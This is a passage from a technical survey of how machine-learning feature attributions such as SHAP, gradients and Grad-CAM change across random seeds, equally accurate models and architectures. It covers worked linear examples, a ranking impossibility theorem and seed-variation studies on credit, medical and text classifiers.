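Slopes are especially free when two features carry nearly the same information. Let x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation r, and let the outcome be 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus noise. The best linear model has weights (0.5, 0.5). If its weights move to (0.5 + t, 0.5 − t), each prediction changes by t(x₁ − x₂). The variance of x₁ − x₂ is 2(1 − r), so the mean squared error rises by

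2t²(1 − r).

| Weights | Extra error at r = 0.98 | Extra error at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| (1.1, −0.1) | 0.0144 | 0.72 |

When the features have a correlation of 0.98, a model with weights (1, 0) ignores x₂ but has an extra error of only 0.01, about 1% of the variance that the best model explains. Reversing the sign of x₂'s weight adds only slightly more error. If the features are independent, the weights (1, 0) add 0.5 to the error, as much as ignoring both features.

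Every model in the table outputs 1 for a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1. With the average person as the reference, interventional SHAP splits this output between the two features as 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 1.1 and −0.1, depending on the model.

The models disagree about unusual people. For someone with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first model outputs 0 and the third outputs 1. But at r = 0.98, the difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.2, so this person's difference of 2 is ten standard deviations from the average. Hardly any dataset would include such a person, and the people it does include provide little evidence about which model is right.

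Brunet and colleagues work out the general linear case for ridge regression, which adds a penalty of α times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error. The weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest form an ellipsoid around the best weights. If feature k is independent of the others, its weight can lie anywhere in an interval of width

2√(ε / (mean of xₖ² + α)).

With unit variance, no penalty and ε = 0.01, the interval has width 0.2, so a weight whose best value is 0.5 can range from 0.4 to 0.6. The interval widens as the covariance with another feature grows. In the two-feature example, the width becomes 2√(ε/(1 − r²)), which is about 1.0 at r = 0.98, so each weight can range from about 0 to 1. The ellipse is long in the direction that raises one weight while lowering the other, and narrow in the direction that raises both. Raising both weights by 0.5 increases the loss by 0.99,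 which is 99 times the increase from moving 0.5 from one weight to the other.

A penalty of α = 0.1 shrinks the interval from 1.0 to about 0.42, which makes the attributions more alike. The penalty excludes lopsided weights because the analyst chose to prefer small ones, not because the data contain more evidence about the two features.

Attributions can also differ because a feature is rare, even if it is uncorrelated with the others. Suppose 1% of applicants have a past bankruptcy, coded as 1, and everyone else has 0. The mean of xₖ² is then 0.01, so by the formula, with ε = 0.01 and no penalty, the weight can move by 1 in either direction. The average error barely rises because the change affects only one applicant in a hundred, but for those applicants the feature's score moves by a full point. Since the score in a linear model changes sign with the weight, a rare feature whose best weight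 is near zero can count for an applicant in one model and against her in another.

### How a seed selects one of these models

Even when many nearly equivalent models exist, training may always find the same one. For example, linear regression on features that aren't perfectly correlated has exactly one best solution, and software that computes it directly returns the same weights for every seed.

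Training in small steps can preserve the effect of the starting weights. In the two-feature example with r = 0.98, suppose the model is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, with a step size of 0.1. Each step removes 39.6% of the remaining error in the sum of the weights, but only 0.4% of the remaining error in their difference. After 100 steps, a run that starts at (0.3, −0.3) reaches about (0.7, 0.3), and a run that starts at (−0.3, 0.3) reaches about (0.3, 0.7). In both runs the squared error is only 0.0016 above the minimum, but the two runs rank the features in opposite orders. After 1,000 steps the weights are within about 0.005 of the best ones, and the two rankings are still opposite.

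In this example, more training eventually makes the difference negligible because the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley and every downhill path leads to the bottom. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex. Yunis (2026) explains in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that training can then settle in a local minimum that is not the lowest. Runs with different starting weights can reach different minima, and training longer does not necessarily bring them closer together.

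However, networks at different minima can still have the same attributions. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, rearranges the weights but doesn't change the function, so implementation-invariant methods give the same attributions.

Research on loss landscapes also suggests that the minima are less separate than they look. *Model Merging* (2026) describes experiments by Garipov and co-workers, who found paths between minima along which training and test loss both stay almost flat. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) likewise describes solutions as basins of equivalent loss rather than isolated points. In the linear example, the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a simple path of this kind. The extra error along it never exceeds 0.01, yet the attribution shifts steadily from one feature to the other.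 A flat path between two networks therefore shows that the models along it perform equally well, but not whether their attributions agree.

*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) studies regions of weight space in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay exactly or nearly constant. The simplest way to build such a region is to add to one layer's weights a matrix that gives zero when multiplied by each input the layer receives from the dataset. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every case, as in the linear example with r = 1. Adding t to a first-layer unit's weight for x₁ and subtracting t from its weight for x₂ then leaves every output on the dataset unchanged, however large t is. But it generally changes the gradient for both features, and it can change the output wherever x₁ and x₂ differ, including on the mixed inputs that interventional SHAP creates.

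Perfectly redundant inputs are a special case, but the inner layers have many more of these directions. In networks trained on images of handwritten digits, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that the weights of the second and third layers could change slightly along 16–64% of their dimensions without affecting the outputs for the images they analysed. Their experiments measured outputs, so they do not show how much attributions vary across these changes, or whether training runs with different seeds end up at different points along these dimensions.

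### No single ranking can fit every model

Networks A and B give the refused applicant the same probability of default, but income ranks first in A and the debt-to-income ratio ranks first in B. A lender might want to publish one ranking that holds whichever network it deploys. In May 2026, Caraker and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the ranking has to meet three conditions. It must be faithful, which means that it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in the model. It must be stable, or the same for all near-equivalent models. And it must be complete, which here means that it orders every pair of features without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

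The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking has to put either income or the ratio first. If it puts income first, then because it is stable, it also puts income first for network B, but a ranking that is faithful to B has to put the ratio first. If it puts the ratio first, it does so for network A too, where a faithful ranking has to put income first.

This argument requires only two acceptable models that order two features differently, so it doesn't depend on correlation, SHAP or random seeds. It applies to both local and global attributions. A lender can avoid the contradiction by dropping one of the conditions. Ranking the features separately for each model gives up stability. Declaring a tie, the usual result of averaging attributions over many models, gives up completeness. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) had already looked for consensus among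 the attributions of near-equivalent models and arrived at partial orders, which leave some pairs of features unranked.

Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument to explain when near-equivalent models will rank two features differently. If exchanging the two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, then swapping these inputs in any model that gives them unequal attributions produces a model with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking. If the training procedure also treats the two features alike, each ranking should appear in half of the runs, assuming that exact ties almost never happen. They give only an informal argument for that assumption. Real features are rarely exactly exchangeable, so the argument describes an ideal case, though pairs such as two measurements of the same tumour come close to it.

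They also formalised their results in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The core theorem assumes only that models with opposite orders exist. Many of the other results depend on some of 16 added axioms, which are assumed without proof. One group of axioms describes gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. These axioms specify how often the trees split on each feature, and that a feature's attribution is proportional to that number. They imply that the dominant feature in a correlated group gets 1/(1 − r²) times the attribution of any other, or 5.3 times at r = 0.9. In experiments at that correlation, the actual ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Lean confirms that the bound follows from the axioms, but it can't check whether the axioms describe real trees. The paper calls such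 bounds order-of-magnitude predictions.

For neural networks, the core theorem applies whenever two acceptable training runs order a pair of features differently. It doesn't predict how often that will happen or how large the difference will be. Caraker and colleagues also prove that opposite orders can arise from a direction in which the loss curves only slightly, as it does between the two weights in the linear example. That proof requires a parameter for each feature whose size determines the feature's rank, and a loss that curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. A typical deep network has no such parameters, and the regions of constant output that Lanzillotta and Hofmann describe are incompatible with the second requirement. Caraker and colleagues sketch an extension to extremely wide networks but label it conjectural.

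### Correlation and similar importance

High correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' scores over many training runs, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from run to run. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the flip rate is

Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate is 50% when the average gap is zero, 16% when it equals one standard deviation, and about 2% when it equals two. Correlation tends to increase σ, because the data constrain the division of credit less tightly, while similar importance means a small Δ. Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with observed flip rates for 1,325 correlated pairs in six datasets. It was accurate for most gaps above half a standard deviation, but for smaller gaps it predicted an average of 40% when the observed rate was 18%.

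Two independent features with equal effects can also swap places, since the symmetry argument does not depend on correlation, but their scores would be nearly equal in every good model. In the linear example with ε = 0.01, the weights of independent features stay between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas at r = 0.98 the same tolerance allows either feature to receive almost all the attribution. Apart from cases such as rare features, a swap generally changes the explanation substantially only when the features are both correlated and similarly important.

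In the breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of the boosted-tree models. The mean area and the mean number of concave points are also correlated, at 0.82, but one is clearly more important, and their order flipped in only 2% of the models.

The size of the difference needed to stabilise the order of two features is less certain. In one experiment on artificial data, Caraker and colleagues varied the correlation between the features and the difference between their true effects. At a correlation of 0.5, a difference of 0.2 was enough to stop the flips, but at 0.99 the flip rate was 48% even with a difference of 1.0. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the flip rate was 48% in this experiment but zero in a finer one in the same paper. Larger differences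 stabilised the ranking in both experiments, but the exact thresholds are unreliable.

The paper uses income and the debt-to-income ratio as its example of an unstable pair. According to its introduction, either can rank higher about half the time when their correlation is around 0.7 to 0.85. In its simulated credit data, where their correlation was 0.99, their order flipped in 8% of the models. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98, but their order never flipped because one was clearly more important.

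## How much attributions vary across random seeds

Retraining a network with a new seed sometimes leaves its attributions almost unchanged, but it can also change them so much that the two networks' explanations for the same person are hardly more alike than one network's explanations for two different people. Black and colleagues found both outcomes when they applied the same procedure to different datasets.

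### Saliency maps on seven datasets

For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks that differed only in their initial weights. The data covered credit risk in Germany and Taiwan, adults' incomes, epileptic seizures, and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They picked 24 networks at random, calculated plain gradients for the test cases, and compared these gradients between all 276 pairs of networks. As a baseline, they compared the gradients for 24 random cases within one network.

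| Dataset | Spearman, same case in two networks | Spearman, different cases in one network | Top-5 agreement, same case in two networks | Top-5 agreement, different cases in one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Seizure | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Adult (incomes) | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

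On the Adult data, two networks give largely similar attributions for each person, and the low baseline correlation of 0.09 means that this similarity is specific to the individual. On German Credit, two networks share an average of only 1.35 of the top five features for the same applicant, compared with 1.0 for two different applicants in the same network. A list of top features therefore provides almost no information about the applicant that would stay the same after retraining.

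German Credit is an extreme example, though. It has only 800 cases, and at least two networks predicted different classes for 57% of the test cases, compared with 6–10% on the other tabular datasets. Black and colleagues explained the class each network predicted, so they may sometimes have compared an explanation for one class with an explanation for the opposite class.

This objection applies much less to Seizure, where the networks were about 98% accurate and disagreed about few cases. Their attributions for the same case were still about as different as those for two unrelated cases, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee stable attributions.

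The two image datasets, with 200 networks each, also gave opposite results. For images of colon tissue, two networks' pixel scores for the same image had an average correlation of 0.92, while scores for different images had a correlation of zero. For pictures of clothing, the correlation was 0.61 in both comparisons. By structural similarity, two networks' maps of the same garment were less alike (0.25) than one network's maps of different garments (0.50).

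Black and colleagues also tested the effect of removing a single case from the training set. On all five tabular datasets, this changed the attributions less than new initial weights did. The Spearman correlation was 0.59 on German Credit, 0.57 on Seizure, and between 0.91 and 0.96 on the others.

All these results are for plain gradients, which can differ greatly between models with similar accuracy. SHAP uses larger changes to the input, so its scores could be more stable across seeds.

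### SHAP scores for credit and insurance

Brunet and colleagues tested SHAP on two credit datasets and one of car insurance claims. For each dataset, they compared 100 networks that differed only in random seed, using 1,000 people held out of training. The networks shared training data, and the SHAP calculations shared reference inputs and coalitions, so this is one of the cleanest measurements of the seed's effect.

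The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the two models had different signed lists of top features, or opposite signs for a top feature. It also includes the mixed sets, whose 36 models could differ in class and settings as well as seed.

| | Credit card default | Give Me Some Credit | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only, top three differ | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Seed only, top five differ | 67% | 47% | 61% |
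| Seed only, opposite sign in top three | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Seed only, opposite sign in top five | 9.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Mixed models, top three differ | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| Mixed models, top five differ | 90% | 70% | 89% |
| Mixed models, opposite sign in top three | 37% | 11% | 13% |
| Mixed models, opposite sign in top five | 55% | 29% | 24% |

The figures for differing lists are high partly because two lists count as different even if only one feature changes. If every disagreement about the top three on the credit card data involved only one feature, two networks would still share 83% of their top three features on average. Gradients had a top-5 agreement of 0.76 on the same Taiwanese data, so the two studies are compatible.

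Sign contradictions are rarer but more serious, because they change whether a fact appears to have hurt or helped an applicant. In about one in ten comparisons on the credit datasets, a top-five feature raised the predicted risk in one network and lowered it in the other.

The choice of reference inputs also affects how much attributions vary across seeds. When Brunet and colleagues replaced the sample of 100 reference inputs with the average applicant, the share of seed-only comparisons with different top-three lists rose to 48–72%. On the credit card data, contradictions in the top five rose from 9% to 20%.

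Disagreement was higher in the mixed sets on every measure, but model class and settings may not account for the whole increase. Every network in the seed-only sets trained on the same cases, whereas in the mixed sets the seed also determined how cases were split between training and validation, so the models trained on different data.

Explanations changed much more often than decisions. When the threshold was set to accept half of the applicants, two models disagreed on 4–13% of people, depending on the dataset and the type of set. As the weak or absent correlations in the previous section indicated, a stable prediction does not reliably signal a stable explanation. For one credit card customer, the networks gave similar probabilities of default, but pay_2, a feature that records past repayment, counted towards default in some networks and against it in others.

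### Pairs of features that change order

Both studies looked at explanations for individuals. Caraker and colleagues instead measured global rankings, using 20 neural networks trained on breast cancer data with 30 features. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 (87%) had a flip rate above 10%, which they classed as unstable. The average flip rate was 28%, which implies an expected Kendall's τ of roughly 0.2 to 0.44 between two of the networks.

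KernelSHAP's own sampling accounts for little of this instability. Rerunning KernelSHAP 20 times on a single network, with a new sample of 50 reference cases each time, left 11% of feature pairs unstable. With 200 reference cases, the share fell to 4%. The features worst perimeter and worst area changed order in 40% of the networks but never in the reruns.

However, the 87% also includes the effect of changing the data, because each seed produced a new split into training and test cases. For boosted trees, fixing the split cut the number of unstable pairs by more than a third. The same proportional drop would leave about 55% of pairs unstable for the neural networks, but Caraker and colleagues did not test this. The measure also counts a swap between the two least important features as much as a swap between the top two.

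Their broader survey of 77 public datasets used boosted trees instead of neural networks. For each dataset, they trained 20 models with different seeds and calculated SHAP scores on a fixed sample of up to 500 cases. They considered only pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5, and counted a dataset as unstable if at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%. By this standard, 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

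The survey did not test whether the most important feature changes, although Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that it does in 68% of these datasets. It could count a dataset as unstable because two features near the bottom of the ranking swapped places.

They also call 68% a conservative estimate, because testing only 20 models misses many unstable pairs. A pair with a true flip rate of 10% has only a 32% chance of crossing the threshold, rising to 60% for a true rate of 15%. But the rule can also overcount unstable pairs, since a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, at least one would cross it about 90% of the time. This may explain part of the jump to 93%, since datasets with more features have many more pairs.

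In a check on eight of the datasets, between 50% and 75% were unstable, depending on the number and depth of the trees and the learning rate.

Correlated features do not always have unstable rankings. Lending Club, a dataset of 32,581 loans, has three pairs of features with correlations of at least 0.5, and none of them was unstable. The borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, so retraining did not reverse their order. But in a simulation by the same researchers with five related kinds of income, the main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43% of refused applicants (details are in the section on credit models).

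### Clusters or a continuum?

An average flip rate of 28% doesn't show whether attributions vary smoothly from run to run or fall into a few distinct groups. If they form groups, an auditor could describe each one and count how many training runs end up in it. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) looked for such groups in logistic regression models and random forests (which average many decision trees) trained on the breast cancer and COMPAS datasets. Each logistic regression experiment used 1,000 runs per data split.

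A clustering algorithm divided the logistic regression attributions into two or three groups on every split of the breast cancer data, and into two groups on every split of COMPAS. On one breast cancer split, the groups contained 556 and 444 models, with average accuracies of 97.1% and 96.3%. For one benign tumour, representative models from the two groups gave probabilities of 0.15 and 0.999 that it was malignant.

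These groups come from the penalty on large weights, not from the seed. The software that fitted the logistic regressions was deterministic, so the models differed only because Bensmail varied this penalty by a factor of 10,000. On the split described above, all models with a penalty setting up to 1.67 were in one group, and all those with a setting of 1.68 or more were in the other. When Bensmail fixed the penalty, the 1,000 runs on each split gave practically identical attributions. Yet Bensmail claims in the paper's abstract that variation in such settings does not explain the differences.

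It is also doubtful that the groups are distinct. Bensmail describes the breast cancer attributions as lying along a smooth curve. The algorithm considered only solutions with two to eight clusters, so it had to divide the attributions somewhere unless they were nearly identical.

The random forests also varied in their settings. On all five splits, their two groups contained almost exactly one third and two thirds of the models, as would be expected if one of three values of some setting had produced the smaller group.

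The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether neural networks that differ only in their seeds form clusters. Bogaert and colleagues raised the same question about their text classifiers but did not answer it.

### Text classifiers

Developers make most text classifiers by taking a language model already trained on a large collection of text and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a specific task. Models fine-tuned from the same language model start with the same weights, so one might expect their attributions to agree.

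In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. The seed controlled the initial weights of the new output layers, the order of the articles, and dropout. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to score each word. The 100 most accurate models had accuracies of 95.4–96.6%, which did not differ significantly. The correlation between the word scores of different models in this group was 0.15 for one news text and 0.42 for another.

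For a sentence about a parliamentary motion, the attributions from two seeds highlighted mainly punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while those from a third highlighted the parties, the government and the European Union. A reader could reasonably conclude from the first two that the classifier relies on style, and from the third that it relies on subject matter.

The correlations come from only two texts of about 50 words each, so they can't establish what is typical. In the same study, a simpler model, a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features such as the share of adjectives, produced identical explanations every time because its training has a single solution, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

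Caraker and colleagues got a much more stable result with DistilBERT, a small English language model. They fine-tuned it with five seeds to classify the sentiment of sentences. The word rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96, and 14.5% of adjacent word pairs were unstable. In the phrase "not bad", the two words swapped places in 40% of runs.

The contrast with CamemBERT may come from the type of score used. Caraker and colleagues used attention weights, which control how much information the model passes between words, and fine-tuning changed the model's parameters only slightly. Attention weights do not measure a word's contribution to the output, so they can stay stable while the contributions change. The test also used only ten sentences.

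### Larger image networks and language models

Evidence on larger image networks is also mixed. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares networks trained on judgments of image authenticity, with ten seeds per architecture. Grad-CAM heatmaps were highly consistent between seeds, though less so for DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3, especially when the comparison covered only the highest-scoring 5% of pixels.

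This agreement may partly reflect where subjects usually appear in a picture, and there is no baseline from different images to test this. The colon tissue result is stronger evidence of stability in this respect, because the maps for different images were uncorrelated.

*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) found large differences between seeds in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. It sorts the networks' patch-level behaviour into three patterns, called aligned, inverted and unexplainable. The training data made some patterns more likely but did not determine the outcome. In one experiment, three seeds on the same data distribution produced all three patterns. With only three seeds per configuration, the experiments show that such differences occur but give little idea of how often. (A later section covers medical images.)

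The features researchers use to interpret language models can also vary across seeds. Researchers often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features contributed little to reconstructing the model's activity. Together they covered much the same region of that activity in every run, but each run divided the region differently, much as equally good models can divide credit differently between two correlated inputs.

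### What separates stable from unstable cases

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) provide the clearest evidence on causes in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, where they changed the task but kept the training procedure the same. They fine-tuned 200 language models per task and compared equally accurate ones. In the simplest task, every ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name alone determined the class. Each model's word scores had a correlation close to 1 with the average, because the name received nearly all the relevance.

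They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. For that class, the correlation with the average fell to about 0.7, which corresponds to roughly 0.5 between two models. The attribution method can score only words that are present, and none of the words in these sentences indicated the class, so the distribution of scores depended more on the seed.

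The same researchers found a significant difference between two realistic tasks: separating astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts, and separating news from opinion in French. They attribute the difference to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary. That is plausible, but the texts also differed in length and language.

These results, like those for Lending Club and Seizure, fit the previous section's explanation that attributions are stable when one feature is clearly more important than its possible substitutes. Seizure's features are successive readings from a one-second recording of brain activity, and neighbouring readings contain much the same information. The colon images are harder to explain, because their attribution maps were stable even though neighbouring pixels are also closely related. For these images, changing the seed altered the attributions no more than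 removing one training image did, which suggests that the initial weights had little influence on the final networks.

Attributions also vary less when the seed can affect less of the model. In their later paper, Bogaert and colleagues compared fully fine-tuned CamemBERT models with models in which they froze the language model and trained only the output layers. The frozen models' attributions varied much less. When the researchers kept only each model's seven highest-scoring words from a short text, the lists from 100 frozen models contained only ten different words in total, while those from the fully fine-tuned models contained most of the words in the text. Caraker and colleagues removed all randomness from training their boosted trees by turning off the random sampling of rows and columns, and 50 seeds then produced 50 identical rankings.

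Stability can also depend on whether the whole ranking is compared or only the top features. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained several kinds of model 100 times each to predict how medical supplies would travel, and compared the SHAP rankings from the first 20 runs. Over all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92, while the two tree-based models averaged 0.76–0.79 because their many unimportant features often changed places. But the tree-based models had the most stable top five, with two runs typically sharing more than four features, compared with fewer than three for the baseline neural network.

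The training data in that study changed along with the seed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the seed either. *RoSHAP* (2026) treats a feature's score as a distribution instead of a single number, and estimates that distribution by resampling the data. Resampling suits a lender that retrains its model every year on new loans, but it can't isolate how much of an applicant's explanation depends on the seed.

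## How much attributions vary across architectures

The architecture determines which functions a model can learn, or learn easily, and the seed affects which of them it learns. A linear model can only add up the separate effects of its features. A decision tree can represent a sudden threshold with a single split, but it can only approximate a smooth trend with a series of steps. Some of the difference between two architectures' attributions is therefore systematic, and averaging over seeds will not remove it.

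### A product that a linear model cannot represent

Suppose the outcome is x₁·x₂, and the features are independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The best linear model is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which explains 89% of the variation in the outcome, while a network can learn the product almost exactly. For a case with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 2, interventional SHAP gives:

| Model | Average output | Output for this case | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
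|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1.2 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Network | 1 | 0.4 | −1.2 | +0.6 |

In the linear model, learning that x₁ is 0.2 always lowers the expected output by 0.8. In the network, learning this lowers the expected output by 0.8 if x₂ is unknown and by 1.6 if x₂ is known to be 2, for an average of 1.2. The features rank in opposite orders in the two models.

Retraining the network might scatter its score for x₁ around −1.2, but the average over many seeds would stay near −1.2. In general, if two architectures' average scores differ by g, and the scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across seeds, the expected squared difference between averages of n runs each is

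g² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/n.

Here g is 0.4. If the network's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the linear model's never changes, the typical difference is 0.5 for a single network and 0.40 for the average of 100. A study that trains one model of each kind can't separate the two parts of this difference. Brunet and colleagues' mixed sets also combined them.

### Models that make the same predictions

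In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana tested whether models of different classes have similar SHAP rankings when they predict the same outcome. On each of 24 datasets, which had between 4 and 856 features, Thackshanaramana trained three kinds of boosted-tree model, a random forest and a logistic regression, with three seeds. The tree models averaged 82–83% accuracy, and logistic regression averaged 79%. The study compared rankings only on test cases that all five models gave the same label. These made up 68% of test cases on average and gave 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models.

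In 35.4% of these comparisons, the Spearman correlation was below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. The 35.4% depends on the mix of models, because six of the ten possible pairs consisted of two tree models. Thackshanaramana reports substantial disagreement in 55.6% of comparisons between a tree model and logistic regression, which implies a rate of roughly 22% between two tree models.

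Part of the gap may come from the SHAP software. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. KernelSHAP's sampling noise was small, but the two tools can also treat absent features differently. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to every model on five of the datasets, the gap in average correlation was 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME fitting a linear function to every model, which makes the model classes look more alike. That is plausible, but using a single method also removes any difference between the two SHAP tools.

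Thackshanaramana treats another experiment as the paper's central result. With the data split fixed, two models from XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, had identical feature rankings despite different seeds, while the average correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.37. Thackshanaramana concludes that variation in training explains none of the gap. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed rebuilds the same model, as it did for Caraker and colleagues. A fairer comparison within the tree class is between XGBoost and a random forest, which had an average correlation of 0.61 with each other in the main study.

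### Where neural networks fit

The 93,510 comparisons include no neural networks. A smaller experiment added them, using plain networks with fully connected layers:

| Pair | Average Spearman correlation | Substantial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Network and network | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Network and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
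| Linear and network | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Substantial disagreements were more than three times as common between two networks as between two tree models. The average correlation between attributions was 0.72 for two tree models, 0.55 for two networks, and 0.51 for a network and a tree model. Switching from a network to a tree model would therefore change the attributions only slightly more than switching to another network.

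To separate systematic differences between classes from noise, we can assume that each model's scores are a pattern common to its class plus independent noise. If two classes had the same pattern, the correlation between them would be the square root of the product of their within-class correlations. For networks and trees, this is √(0.552 × 0.717) = 0.63, and the observed 0.51 is 81% of that. For linear models and trees, the observed correlation is only 68% of the value expected if their patterns were the same. Networks therefore seem to have more in common with trees than linear models do, which is expected if networks and trees can both learn interactions. Averaged rank correlations fit this noise model only roughly, so the percentages are approximate.

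Thackshanaramana attributes the variation between networks to their initial weights and the order of the training data, and acknowledges that an explanation based on model class does not fit this variation well.

### Is the gap permanent?

The paper also offers a theorem for cases where the true relationship contains an interaction, meaning that one feature's effect depends on another's value. According to the theorem, tree models then agree with one another more than they agree with linear models, and the gap stays above some positive amount however large the dataset.

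The argument is that any two tree models converge to the same function, and so to the same SHAP scores, as the data grow. A tree model's SHAP score for one feature can depend on the value of another, while a linear model's cannot, so the two types of model rank features differently for some cases.

The proof of convergence assumes that the models assign equal labels, but SHAP normally explains the score behind a label. Suppose the models in the product example assign the positive label only when the output is above 1.5. Both then label the case negative, even though their outputs are 0.4 and 1.2 and their rankings are opposite. If SHAP explained the labels, a tree model and a linear model that agreed on the label for every input would have identical attributions.

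The argument works better if it assumes that the tree models' scores converge, instead of assuming equal labels. *Optimization by gradient boosting* (Biau and Cadre, 2017) gives conditions under which boosted models' predictions approach the best possible ones as the sample grows. Two such models would end up with the same scores, and a linear model could not match them if the best predictor contained an interaction.

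According to the theorem, the gap vanishes only if the true relationship has no interactions or if the two classes can approximate the same functions. The first exception is wrong as stated. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let the outcome be x₁² + x₂. These variables don't interact, but the best linear model is 1 + x₂, which ignores x₁. At (2, 1), an accurate tree model would give x₁ a score of about 3 and x₂ about 1, while the linear model gives them 0 and 1.

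The second exception probably covers trees and neural networks. *Infinitesimal gradient boosting* (2021) proves that a space of functions built from trees is dense in L², so functions in it can approximate any function with a finite mean square as closely as desired in mean squared error. Sufficiently wide neural networks have the same property. If neither class has a size limit, the theorem predicts no permanent gap between them, although Thackshanaramana says it applies to neural networks. Size limits can bring the gap back. For example, no sum of trees that each split on at most two features can represent an interaction among three.

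The measured gap between trees and networks must then come from limited model size, limited data or the kinds of functions training tends to find. It might shrink with more data, but the experiments did not test this.

The experiments also do not show that interactions cause most of the gap between trees and linear models. Agreement fell to 0.29 on datasets with more than 50 features, but such datasets also tend to have more correlated features that can replace each other. For 200 people in the Adult income data, XGBoost consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked years of education, sex and age highest. The relationship feature has values such as "husband" and "wife", so the trees could get much of the information about sex from it without any interaction.

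### Convolutional networks and transformers

Among studies of neural networks that process images, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, the image authenticity study described earlier, comes closest to separating systematic from random differences. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the Grad-CAM maps from ten runs of each of six architectures and compared the averages. Correlations between architectures were generally moderate at most, whereas those between runs of the same architecture averaged 0.78 to 0.99.

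The difference between architectures looks systematic, but the ten runs retrained only the last layers on top of a single pretrained network per architecture. Averaging the runs therefore could not remove the effect of the pretraining seed. To separate that effect from the effect of architecture, the researchers would have needed to pretrain each architecture several times.

Heatmaps can also differ because an attribution method suits one architecture better than another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image classifiers by checking whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the main object. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box in 98% of images with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but in only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, a transformer that uses a form of attention requiring less computation.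 A randomly chosen pixel would fall inside the box about 61% of the time. Each classifier's ranking of the methods by this measure had an average correlation of only 0.35 with the other classifiers' rankings.

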